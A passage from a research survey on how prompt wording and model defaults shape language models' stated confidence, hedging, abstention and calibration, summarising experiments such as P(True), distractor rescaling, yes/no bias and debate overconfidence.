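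The prompt also changed the ratings. Over all questions, including the forced guesses, GPT-5 mini's ECE was 0.172 in the cutoff condition and 0.104 with I-CALM. Llama 3's fell too, but only from 0.533 to 0.446, so it remained extremely overconfident.

When only the payoffs were removed from GPT-5 mini's prompt, the model answered 76% of the questions, and 43% of those answers were wrong. When only the principles were removed, it answered 68%, and 42% of those answers were wrong. When only the request for a numerical rating was removed, it answered just 25%, so that request seems to have kept it from abstaining too readily.

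About 80% of GPT-5 mini's forced guesses were wrong, and it gave many of the wrong ones confidence ratings between 10% and 40%. So a model that often sounds sure can give a guess a low rating. The experiment doesn't show whether the low ratings reflect real doubt about the question or follow from the "I don't know" that the model has just written, much as writing an explanation can lead a model to give a high rating.

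Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) got a much more discouraging result in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* They told ten models that a right answer earned 1 point and an abstention 0, and varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100. At a penalty of 100, answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 99% confident. The models still answered nearly every question, and their stated confidence hardly changed. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

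The ratings were still somewhat useful. On the very hard questions of Humanity's Last Exam, at penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5 mini's average score, scaled by the penalty, was −0.54. When the researchers used its stated confidence and the correct threshold to decide whether it should answer, the score rose to −0.09. Much of this gain comes from declining nearly every question, which is sensible when the model is usually wrong and errors are heavily penalized.

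The most likely reason for the conflict is that I-CALM rewards the model for abstaining. Zong and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini responded far more to the reward for "I don't know" than to the penalty for errors. This distinction shouldn't matter to an agent that calculates expected points. Subtracting 0.4 from each of I-CALM's scores and dividing by 0.6 removes the reward for abstaining but keeps the same 70% threshold, giving 1 for a right answer, about −2.3 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The models therefore seem to react to the announced reward without calculating a threshold. The two studies also used different questions, so this explanation needs a direct test.

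Training models to follow a threshold in the prompt has also proved difficult. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier attempt in which researchers drew thresholds from the whole range during training. They blamed its failure on the noise this created.

### Forceful wording

*Demands Are All You Need* (2026), a student's experiment published on the forum LessWrong, measured how demanding a straight answer affects hedging. It put 50 factual questions and 50 opinion questions to GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each question came in three versions, for a total of 900 responses: with an invitation to add caveats, with nothing added, and with a demand for a straight answer without qualifiers. GPT-4o mini scored each response from 0 (no hedging) to 4 (no commitment to an answer).

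| Questions | Caveats invited | Nothing added | Straight answer demanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Opinion | 2.38 | 1.59 | 0.43 |
| All | 1.59 | 0.83 | 0.21 |

All three models hedged much less when instructed to. The effect is far too large to be due to chance, though the scoring was rough. A human rater gave exactly the same score in 67 of 100 sampled responses and came within one point in 92. The two added sentences differ in content as well as tone, since one asks for caveats and the other forbids them. The experiment largely shows that models follow instructions about style.

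The experiment doesn't show that the models became more or less certain, or better calibrated. The student didn't measure accuracy, and most of the factual questions were easy. When invited to add caveats, a model would qualify even the boiling point of water. In one response, Claude said that eating meat is unethical, then added that it had left out the qualifications because the user wanted none, and that leaving them out was misleading.

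Removing hedges can also remove information. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones without being asked to. These hedges are a weak signal of error (an AUROC of 0.56), and a prompt that suppresses every hedge removes that signal. A prompt that makes models hedge every answer removes it too, because hedging helps a reader only when it is more common in wrong answers than in right ones.

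### Permission to speculate

An experiment on video comes closest to a controlled test of permission to guess. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues*, asked ten models 1,721 questions about short videos. For 429 of them, the video doesn't show the answer but contains a clue. In one video, a worker scrapes a patch of floor next to finished flooring, which suggests what work comes next. The right response to these questions is a guess that the model marks as uncertain, for instance with "probably".

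When asked simply for a brief answer, no model gave a suitable guess on more than 3.3% of these questions. In 77% of cases on average, the models gave the answer that the clue supports, but they almost always stated it as fact. A second prompt allowed a direct answer, a hedged guess or a refusal. With this prompt, GPT-6.1 Terra's share of suitable guesses rose from 3.3% to 49.8%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's rose from 2.1% to 24.3%. Two of the eight open models instead refused more than half of these questions. One of them, Qwen3-VL-8B, refused 51.3% and gave a suitable guess on only 1.6%.

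Permission can therefore make a model's wording reflect the evidence better, at least in the strongest model tested. Other models may need training. After fine-tuning on 546 questions, including 147 whose target answer was a hedged guess, Qwen3-VL-8B guessed suitably 40.4% of the time. But the second prompt introduced guessing and refusing together, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of permission to guess. It also didn't include confidence ratings.

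In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) happened to use wording closer to "speculate". They took questions that a small model had answered correctly six times out of six, then asked them again with different instructions. One set included a prompt that said not to speculate. Another described a weak student called Bob for whom a guess was better than no answer. All three models made more mistakes with the second set. On Natural Questions, for example, Llama 3.1 8B got 13.9% wrong with the second set and 10.6% with the first. However, the prompts about Bob also contained deliberate typos and said that a low mark was enough to pass, so the difference can't be attributed to permission to guess. This study didn't collect ratings either.

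No published experiment appears to test whether adding only the word "speculate", or only a sentence saying that mistakes are acceptable, changes a model's stated confidence. Such a test would ask the same questions with and without the added text and request a rating in the same format each time. It would need a neutral sentence of similar length as a control, because any added text might shift the ratings. It would also need several paraphrases, because a result from one wording might not hold for others. In *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), ratings varied more when researchers reworded the request for a rating than when they reworded the request for an answer.

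The test should also get an answer to every question, asking for a best guess if the model refuses, as Zong and colleagues did. Otherwise, permission to guess could lead the model to answer hard questions it would normally decline, which would lower its accuracy and make its ratings look worse even if they hadn't changed. Researchers could also add a condition in which they supply the answer and vary only the permission, so that a change in the rating couldn't come from a change in the answer.

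The main result should be AUROC, since permission might lower every rating equally, which would leave AUROC unchanged. With 1,000 questions, half answered correctly, the 95% margin of error on an AUROC of 0.70 is about 0.03, so a much smaller test could easily miss a real improvement.

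## Experiments with yes/no questions about an answer

A user can also show a model an answer and ask whether it is right. "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" is a question about the world. "Is your answer correct?" is too, because whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on who wrote it. Models do tend to overrate their own answers, however, as *UQ* (2025) found with unsolved research questions. "Do you know the capital of Australia?" is a question about the model, and the true reply can differ between models. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) drew this distinction and tested models on both kinds of question.

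A yes/no judgment gives a user little information if the model nearly always says "yes". In *The Riddle of Reflection* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 39% of a set of Indian riddles and then judged its own answers. It confirmed every right answer but rejected only 4.3% of the wrong ones. The AUROC of a yes/no signal is the average of those two rates, which here is 0.52. A "yes" raised the chance that an answer was right from 39% to about 40%.

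### Reading the probability of "True"

Kadavath and colleagues got a finer rating from the same kind of question with the method called P(True), which has three steps:

1. The model answers a question, such as who the first US president was.
2. The researchers put the question and the answer into a new prompt, which asks whether the proposed answer is (A) True or (B) False.
3. They read the probabilities the model gives to "(A)" and "(B)" as its next output. The probability of "(A)" is P(True).

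With only two fixed labels to choose from, the model no longer splits its probability among different wordings of the same answer.

The researchers used Anthropic models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters, nearly all of them trained only to predict text. They first asked about answers written by people, using one right and one wrong option from each multiple-choice question in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. The largest model's P(True) was well calibrated except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident.

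The models had more trouble judging their own answers. The questions covered trivia, arithmetic, grade-school math, missing words in stories, and short computer programs. With a fixed prompt of six worked examples, the largest model's P(True) clearly separated right answers from wrong ones, but it was poorly calibrated and often close to 50%. With 20 examples from the same task in the prompt, P(True) was reasonably well calibrated. Calibration improved more than AUROC, perhaps because the examples show the model how often answers on that task are right.

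Models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller models. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers may lie close to its boundary between true and false. A model gives answers that it rates as plausible, so plausibility does little to distinguish its wrong answers from its right ones.

Showing the model several of its own attempts improved P(True) on all the short-answer tasks, and improved it less on programs and written math solutions. The researchers sampled five answers to each question, listed them all in the prompt, and asked whether a particular one was true. In their example, the question is who the third US president was. The list contains Thomas Jefferson twice and James Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each, and the prompt asks about Monroe. The list gives the model the alternatives and how often each came up. Two programs or written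 solutions seldom match word for word, which may be why the list helped less on those tasks.

Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict the probability that they would answer a question correctly, before proposing an answer. On TriviaQA, the largest model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.864. But a model could do well at this just by recognizing hard questions, so they compared two models of the same size trained on different text. On questions that only model A got right, A's average prediction was 46% and B's was 41%. On questions that only B got right, A's was 41% and B's was 48%. The predictions reflected each model's own knowledge a little, but much of what they measured seems to have been general difficulty.

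### The same question put to a chat model

Kadavath and colleagues warned that P(True) might work less well after RLHF. Tian and colleagues tried it on GPT-3.5. Because they couldn't read the model's token probabilities, they estimated P(True) by asking the question repeatedly and counting how often the model chose "True". They compared this with sampled agreement, using the most common of ten answers. As before, their AUC is not AUROC, and higher is better.

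| Measure | TriviaQA: ECE, AUC | SciQ: ECE, AUC | TruthfulQA: ECE, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.140, 0.869 | 0.256, 0.752 | 0.451, 0.418 |
| Share of "True" replies | 0.164, 0.826 | 0.312, 0.677 | 0.470, 0.384 |

The true/false question did worse than sampled agreement on every measure, and both methods had a higher ECE than asking for a guess and a number in one reply. On SciQ, temperature scaling lowered the ECE of sampled agreement to 0.180 but barely changed the true/false question's, which was 0.309. A likely reason is that GPT-3.5 often chose "True" every time. That gives a rating of exactly 100%, which temperature scaling can't change.

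The comparison isn't quite even, though. The true/false question was about a single sampled answer, which is probably wrong more often than the most common answer among ten samples. The prompt also had no worked examples, and these had made a large difference to calibration in the earlier experiments.

### Leaning towards yes or no

A model may also favour one of the two replies regardless of the question. Kadavath and colleagues found a similar bias when they replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above". Even their largest model chose it too rarely, and including 20 examples in the prompt didn't fix this.

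People who answer surveys tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown, which psychologists call acquiescence bias. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models for it on nine tasks, most of them about passages from legal texts. One prompt named both options, such as whether a contract clause was "Valid" or "Void". Another asked "Is this clause valid?" and required a yes or no. For the English questions, the table shows the share of replies that gave the second option or the equivalent "no".

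| Model | Both options named | Yes/no question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 41% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 20% | 62% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 12% | 29% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 63% |

"No" answers became 31% to 203% more common, the opposite of what acquiescence bias would produce. Both correct and mistaken "no" answers increased in all five models, so the wording did more than correct errors. The results in German and Polish followed no consistent pattern. For example, GPT-4o's "no" answers were less common than expected in German and more common than expected in Polish.

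The English results fit a tendency to reject the statement better than a preference for the word "no" regardless of its meaning, which is what Braun concludes. Braun's conclusion rests partly on the many "no" replies that most of the models also gave to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", where "no" means that the clause is valid. But all five models gave that reply less often than they chose the equivalent option when the prompt named both options. GPT-4o, for example, chose that option 2,129 times but said "no" only 1,476 times. Trouble with the double negative could also explain the replies about disagreement. Braun tried only one wording of each prompt, and other kinds of text might give different results.

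A larger test suggests that the direction of the lean depends on the model. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) gave 29 models short problems about words such as "probably" and "might". In one problem, the model is told that Savir is probably going to be at a party and has to answer whether Savir might be there. They measured each model's lean as its accuracy when "yes" is correct minus its accuracy when "no" is correct. A model that always answers "yes" scores +1, one that always answers "no" scores −1, and one that guesses at random scores 0.

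Fifteen models leaned towards "yes" and fourteen towards "no". The smallest Qwen3 model leaned towards "yes" (+0.84) and the 14-billion-parameter one towards "no" (−0.39), so models from one family can lean in opposite directions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned slightly towards "yes" (+0.10), while Claude Opus 4.7 (−0.25) and GPT-5.4-mini (−0.34) leaned towards "no". Only nine of the 29 models did better than chance both when "yes" was correct and when "no" was correct.

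Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B. In the first, the yes/no wording almost tripled its "no" replies, but in the second its lean was close to zero (+0.03). A lean measured on one kind of question may therefore not carry over to another, including questions about the model's own answers. Hasan and colleagues turned off written reasoning wherever they could, so their results may not apply to models that reason in writing before they reply.

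### What a lean does to confidence

Suppose a model's evidence supports a P(True) of 80% for a right answer and 40% for a wrong one, and a lean towards "yes" multiplies the odds of "yes" by four. The odds for the right answer rise from 4 to 16, and P(True) rises to 94%. The odds for the wrong answer rise from 2/3 to 8/3, and P(True) rises to 73%. The model is overconfident about both. If it has to reply with one word, it says "yes" to both, although it would have rejected the wrong answer without the lean.

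A constant lean toward "yes" still leaves the right answer with the higher probability, so it doesn't change AUROC when researchers can read the probabilities precisely. Dividing the odds by four would correct the calibration, but temperature scaling would not, because it always leaves a 50% rating at 50%. When researchers can only count replies, a strong lean also damages the ranking, because many right and wrong answers tie at 100%.

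Asking the question both ways can cancel a constant lean. Let *o* be the odds that the answer is right, according to the model's evidence, and let *k* be the factor by which the lean multiplies the odds of "yes". The odds of "yes" are *ko* when the prompt asks whether the answer is right and *k*/*o* when it asks whether the answer is wrong. The lean then drops out:

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,o}{k/o}} = o$$

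In the example, the model gives "yes" a probability of 94% when asked whether the right answer is right, and 50% when asked whether it is wrong. These add up to 144% instead of 100%, which reveals the lean toward "yes". The odds of "yes" are about 16 to 1 for the first question and 1 to 1 for the second. Dividing the first odds by the second and taking the square root gives odds of 4 to 1, which is the original 80%. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) applies the same requirement to models that simulate people's opinions, by checking whether their probabilities for a claim and its opposite add up to 100%.

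The correction works only if the lean is equally strong in both wordings, and small changes in wording can make it unequal. Hasan and colleagues compared questions that began "Is it incorrect that" or "Is it invalid to conclude that" with versions that used "not correct" and "not valid". Claude Sonnet 4.6 said "yes" to 24% of the questions with "incorrect" or "invalid" and 85% of those with "not", and its accuracy fell from 79% to 18%. In English, "Is it not correct that...?" can invite agreement, so some of those replies may reflect a reasonable reading of an ambiguous question. That ambiguity makes the phrasing a poor choice for a reversed confidence question.

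### Asking about rival answers separately

The lean can also vary from question to question. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, propose that a model is more inclined to accept a claim when it has little information about the subject, because the claim's appearance in the prompt then counts as evidence for it. Such a model might give 60% to the claim that an actor was born in 1980 and, in a separate prompt, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990.

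To correct for this, they have the model produce rival answers, called distractors, and rate each one in its own prompt. They assume that the model inflates its confidence in all the answers to a question by the same factor. If exactly one answer is right, the uninflated ratings should add up to 1, so the sum of the actual ratings estimates that factor. The corrected rating of answer *i* is

$$c_i' = \frac{c_i}{\max\left(1,\ \sum_j c_j\right)}$$

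Here is an illustration with invented numbers.

| Question | Separate ratings | Sum | Main answer after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia | Sydney 90%, Canberra 60%, Melbourne 50% | 200% | Sydney 45% |
| Capital of France | Paris 95%, Lyon 3%, Marseille 2% | 100% | Paris 95% |

Before rescaling, the wrong answer (Sydney) is rated almost as high as the right one (Paris), but afterwards they are 50 points apart. If the three ratings added up to only 70%, the formula would not change them, since the right answer might be missing from the list.

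Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested the idea by having Qwen3-8B rate ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 TriviaQA questions. The ratings often added up to more than 1, and the total was higher on average when the model's main answer was wrong. Rescaling the ratings so they add up to 1 should therefore lower those of wrong answers more than those of right ones, which correcting for a constant bias can't do.

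The table shows P(True) before and after rescaling, with sampled agreement for comparison. The first four models answered TriviaQA questions, and the last two answered the harder SimpleQA questions.

| Model | P(True): ECE, AUROC | Rescaled P(True): ECE, AUROC | Sampled agreement: ECE, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.240, 0.817 | 0.171, 0.853 | 0.236, 0.785 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.387, 0.720 | 0.084, 0.806 | 0.233, 0.780 |
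| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.189, 0.826 | 0.168, 0.845 | 0.065, 0.808 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.300, 0.702 | 0.218, 0.791 | 0.303, 0.713 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.547, 0.644 | 0.164, 0.729 | 0.220, 0.750 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.409, 0.617 | 0.105, 0.662 | 0.170, 0.748 |

Rescaling improved ECE and AUROC for all six models. Lower ratings alone would explain much of the fall in ECE, especially on SimpleQA, where the models are often wrong. They would not explain the rise in AUROC, so the rival answers must have supplied some information about which answers were wrong. Rescaled P(True) ranked answers better than sampled agreement did on TriviaQA, but worse on SimpleQA. Averaging the two gave a higher AUROC than either alone for all six models.

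Asking for several guesses in one reply, as Tian and colleagues did, may miss this information, because ratings the model makes add up to 100% don't show how readily it would accept each answer separately. For GPT-4.1, asking for ten guesses with ratings in one reply gave an AUROC of 0.632, compared with 0.729 for asking separate questions and rescaling.

The method is harder to use in an ordinary chat because the results in the table depend on token probabilities. When Wang and Stengel-Eskin used stated percentages and had the models list rival answers, the rescaled ratings had an AUROC of only 0.607 for GPT-4.1 and 0.595 for Gemini. The method also needs a way to recognize answers that mean the same thing, because counting "Sydney" and "Sydney, Australia" as rivals would wrongly halve the rating. They used a small language model for this. Without it, Qwen3-8B's ECE after rescaling was 0.358,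 worse than with no rescaling.

### Rewording the question about a fixed answer

Meyer and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash answer TriviaQA questions and give a rating with each answer. In a separate request, the researchers then asked for the probability that the answer was true, and the models replied with a number.

The second request lowered DeepSeek's AUROC from 0.956 to 0.920 but raised Sonnet's from 0.937 to 0.959. ECE rose for both models, from 0.029 to 0.133 for DeepSeek and from 0.048 to 0.075 for Sonnet. DeepSeek's ECE rose because it became underconfident, giving an average rating of 78% when 91% of its answers were right.

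The researchers then kept the answers fixed and asked about them in two more ways. They used a reworded prompt to ask for the chance, from 0 to 100, that the answer was correct. They also used a reversed prompt to ask for the chance that it was incorrect, and subtracted the result from 100%. The table compares the results from both prompts with those from the separate request for the probability that the answer was true.

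| Model | New prompt | Average change in rating | Ratings that crossed 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | Reworded | 8.4 points | 9.1% |
| DeepSeek Flash | Reversed | 4.3 points | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Reworded | 5.3 points | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Reversed | 6.6 points | 6.1% |

A user who checked every answer rated below 80% would therefore decide differently about 4% to 9% of the answers, depending only on how the prompt asked the question. Reversing the question changed DeepSeek's ratings less than rewording it did. The changes are also too small for either model to have had a large constant bias, meaning that it added the same number of points to whichever chance the prompt asked about. Reversing the question would move the rating by twice that number, so the bias could be no more than about 3 points.

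No wording was better for both models. The reworded prompt raised DeepSeek's AUROC from 0.920 to 0.944, while the two new prompts lowered Sonnet's from 0.959 to 0.927 and 0.909. These differences are weak evidence, because the study kept only 99 questions, of which DeepSeek got nine wrong and Sonnet eight. With eight errors, moving one wrong answer from the bottom of the confidence ranking to the top would lower AUROC by 0.125. The shares that crossed 80% were also only four to nine answers. Some of Sonnet's changes may also be due to chance, because the researchers couldn't turn off random sampling for that model.

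## How certain deployed models sound and how often they are wrong

The experiments so far changed the request and compared the results. This section is about how certain models sound by default, when the request encourages neither certainty nor doubt. A model can sound certain in three ways. It can leave out hedges, writing "The capital is Sydney" where a person in doubt would write "I think it's Sydney". It can give a high number when a user asks it to rate its confidence. It can also answer when "I don't know" would be a better reply.

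A model can have one of these defaults without the others. In Zong and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 mini seldom declined a question unless the prompt allowed it to, yet it often gave low confidence ratings to the guesses it was forced to make. A model that is right 98% of the time should state most answers plainly, rate them near 100% and seldom decline to answer, so none of the three defaults is a fault in itself. Evidence about how certain a model sounds therefore means little without its error rate.

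### Hedges in ordinary answers

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, studied nine models publicly available in 2023, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B. They asked 284 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, using 49 prompts. They searched the answers for "strengtheners", such as "I'm 100% certain", and "weakeners", such as "I'm not sure".

With a plain prompt, only 5% of answers contained any expression of certainty or doubt. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the share to 16%, and asking the models to express their certainty raised it to 65%. But the questions were multiple-choice, which people usually answer with a single letter and no hedge. The 5% also comes from a single prompt, so it is weak evidence about the longer answers models write in ordinary conversations.

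Averaged over all the other prompts, 20% of answers contained a strengthener and 14% a weakener. Of the answers with a strengthener, 47% were wrong, which is a very high error rate for answers marked as confident. The phrases were still somewhat informative, since 68% of the answers with a weakener were wrong. Treating strengtheners as a high confidence rating and weakeners as a low one gives an AUROC of about 0.60 among the answers that contained either. These figures are for models from 2023, and the 47% shouldn't be read as an error rate for current ones.

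A model might also use hedges in its own way, such as writing "perhaps" only when it is fairly sure. This would mislead people at first but would still inform anyone who learned the pattern. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 question sets. They told the models to hedge when uncertain, so their results cover what hedges mean but not how often models hedge by default.

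They measured the model's confidence in each sentence *s* by a form of sampled agreement, the share of further responses that didn't contradict the sentence. They then averaged this confidence over the *S* sentences that contained a given hedge *E*:

$$\text{MIC}(E) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s\,\text{containing}\,E} \text{conf}(s)$$

MIC stands for "marker internal confidence". If a model wrote "I think" in three sentences, and 60%, 70% and 80% of the further responses were compatible with them, the MIC of "I think" would be 0.70.

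On new questions from the same set, a hedge's MIC differed from the measured confidence by an average of 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. When Liu and Cohan applied the MIC values from one question set to another, the average error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. GPT-5's average error rose from 0.11 to 0.26, so the same hedge from GPT-5 can go with quite different levels of confidence on different kinds of question.

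Different hedges also had similar values. Within a question set, their standard deviation averaged only 16% of their mean for GPT-5 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, although confidence in individual sentences generally ranged from 0 to 1. Gemini 3.1 Pro had one of the smallest errors across question sets (0.12), but this may be partly because its hedges all had nearly the same value.

Most models' hedges stayed in a similar order from one question set to another. Much of that consistency came from Liu and Cohan counting the absence of a hedge as a separate category. Without that category, the average rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. A reader can probably learn something from whether these models hedge, but much less from which hedge they use.

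### Ratings on request

When Sánchez asked for ratings, GPT-5.6 Sol never gave one below 90. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of stated ratings on 30 open-weight models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Each model answered eight sets of questions with fixed options and gave a confidence score from 0 to 10 for each answer. The researchers compared the score with the token probability of the chosen option.

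Stated confidence scores and token probabilities were only weakly correlated across questions, with an average correlation of 0.135, where 1 is perfect. One reason is that the stated scores often bunched near the top of the scale. The weak correlation doesn't show that the stated scores were the worse measure, because token probabilities are often miscalibrated too.

The scores also depended on the wording around the question, so a model has no single default rating. When criticism, approval or an irrelevant remark came before the question, models stated higher confidence, and their scores followed token probability less closely. Asking for a score that reflected the model's internal probabilities made no significant difference.

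A model's confidence ratings can be useful even when they are too high. Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 replies to each question from GPT-4.1 nano. A majority vote was right 73.1% of the time. Weighting each vote by the model's choice of "very confident", "moderately confident" or "uncertain" raised this to 75.3%, and weighting by a score from 0 to 10 raised it to 78.3%. The test covered only one model. The majority vote also used replies to a prompt that didn't ask for confidence, so the change of prompt may explain some of the gain.

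Models also tend to overestimate their chance of success before they start a task. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to predict whether they would solve each of 1,140 Python tasks. They turned off reasoning so the models couldn't solve a task before predicting. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most ranked the tasks by likelihood of success better than chance. Overconfidence fell steadily from the least to the most capable Claude model, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

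Working on a task didn't reliably correct these estimates. Barkan and colleagues had ten models attempt 500 multi-step software repairs and asked for a new estimate after each action. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at the end than at the start at giving their successes higher estimates than their failures. Similarly, seeing the finished code didn't clearly improve the estimates of Kaddour and colleagues' three models.

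### When both sides expect to win

A debate can reveal overconfidence without the answer key that most tests need, because the two sides can't both win. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* used debates to test ten models from 2024 and 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and DeepSeek's chat model. The models held 60 debates on six policy questions, and each side privately rated its chance of winning after each of its three speeches.

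The two sides rated their chance of winning at 72.9% on average after the opening speeches and 83.3% after the closing ones, when the average should have been 50%. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended up rating their chance at 75% or more.

To rule out the possibility that models expected to win because they believed they were stronger than their opponents, the researchers had each model debate a copy of itself and told it that the two sides were equally capable. The models' average confidence in winning still rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. When the researchers also told them that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, the average started at 50.0% and rose to 57.1%.

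These results fit the idea that writing in favour of a position commits a model to it, since each debater writes three speeches for its own side. The task may exaggerate the effect, because a debater has to argue as an advocate and rates its chances before seeing the opponent's latest speech. Human debaters are also optimistic at the start of a debate. College debaters studied by Meer and Van Wesep (2007) put their chances of winning at 65% on average, though their ratings varied much more than the models' did.

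### Answering instead of abstaining

The third default has changed a good deal since 2025, at least in some models. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a benchmark from the independent model-testing company Artificial Analysis, covers facts in law, health, science, business and other fields. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so abstaining doesn't lower it.

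When the test appeared in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the best models scored only slightly above 0, which means they gave almost as many wrong answers as right ones. Claude 4.1 Opus came first mainly because it gave relatively few wrong answers when it didn't have the right one. GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 came next because they got more questions right.

Scores have since risen sharply. On the first version of the test, Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra a net score of 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 a 43. The current version leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowers most models' scores, but Claude Fable 5.2 still scores 67. Readers can calculate how many answers a model got wrong from its accuracy and net score.

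| Model and test version | Right | Wrong | Partly right or no answer | Wrong, as a share of all questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, first version | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, current version | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

The last column is what Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate. Fable 5.2 makes far fewer errors than the best models of a year earlier, mostly because it answers more questions correctly. When it doesn't have the right answer, it still gives a wrong one more than half the time.

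Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have a hallucination rate of only 4%, meaning that they abstain or give a partial answer on 96% of the questions they don't get right. That doesn't prove that they are good at identifying which questions they would get wrong, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Even LFM3-1.7B, which has fewer than two billion parameters, has a rate of 8%.

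Newer models don't always abstain more, even when they come from the same developer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions answered without access to search or documents. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. The additional wrong answers make the newer model riskier for users who don't check what it tells them.

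Short factual questions may also miss overconfidence in longer work. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which expert teams used Mythos 5.2 on biology problems. Anthropic concluded that the model was "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty", partly because it overestimated the novelty of minor variations on existing work. This is a judgment about the model's reports, not a measurement of its stated confidence, but readers would find claims about novelty hard to check.

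High estimates and rare abstention may be connected. In another of Barkan and colleagues' experiments, models received nine offers in a row to do coding tasks. Success earned a dollar, failure cost a dollar, and the researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve about half of them. The models could see the results of their earlier attempts, yet every model's average estimate of success stayed above 50%.

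The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 became much more profitable, mainly by accepting fewer offers rather than choosing better ones. Barkan and colleagues found that all the models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates of success. On this account, models attempt too much because they overestimate their chances, and more accurate estimates would fix their decisions.

Wang and colleagues' results suggest the opposite, since their models answered nearly every question regardless of the penalty or their own ratings. Unlike Wang and colleagues, Barkan and colleagues offered an explicit choice to accept or decline before any work began, and they showed the models the results of earlier choices. Either difference could make a model's decision depend more on its estimate, but neither study tested this.

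### Models that underrate themselves

The tendency towards certainty has exceptions. In the debates, Gemini 2.0 Flash rated its chance of winning against a copy of itself at 43% on average, and at 36% when the prompt said the chance was exactly 50%. Its ratings varied widely from debate to debate, and it started at 65% against other models, so its ratings weren't low in general. In Zhou and colleagues' study, two of the smaller models, Llama 2 7B and Claude Instant, used more weakeners than strengtheners. DeepSeek Flash was also underconfident when Meyer and colleagues asked about its answers in a separate request.

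This may be partly because a model's confidence ratings change less than its accuracy does. A model that says 90% every time is overconfident on a test where it gets 60% right and underconfident on one where it gets 97% right. As models improve, the same ratings can go from too high to too low on easy questions. A claim that models are overconfident should therefore specify the questions as well as the models.

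### What readers make of the wording

Leaving out hedges matters because people can take a plain statement as a confident one. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people questions about the capitals of little-known countries, along with the opening words of an AI system's reply, and asked them to choose between relying on the reply and looking up the answer later. They relied on nearly 90% of the replies that began with a strengthener, such as "I'm sure", and on nearly 90% of the plain ones. When a reply began with a weakener, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

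In a longer version of the task, other participants answered 50 questions and learned after each one whether they had chosen well. One group saw five confident wrong answers among the first 20 questions. It scored lower than a group that saw only well-calibrated wording, and it continued to do worse on the later questions, even though the wording there was well calibrated again.

People also respond to the length of an explanation. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) ran experiments in which 301 people each read answers to 40 questions, with explanations written by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, measured by token probability for multiple-choice questions and by P(True) for trivia.

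| Model and questions | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

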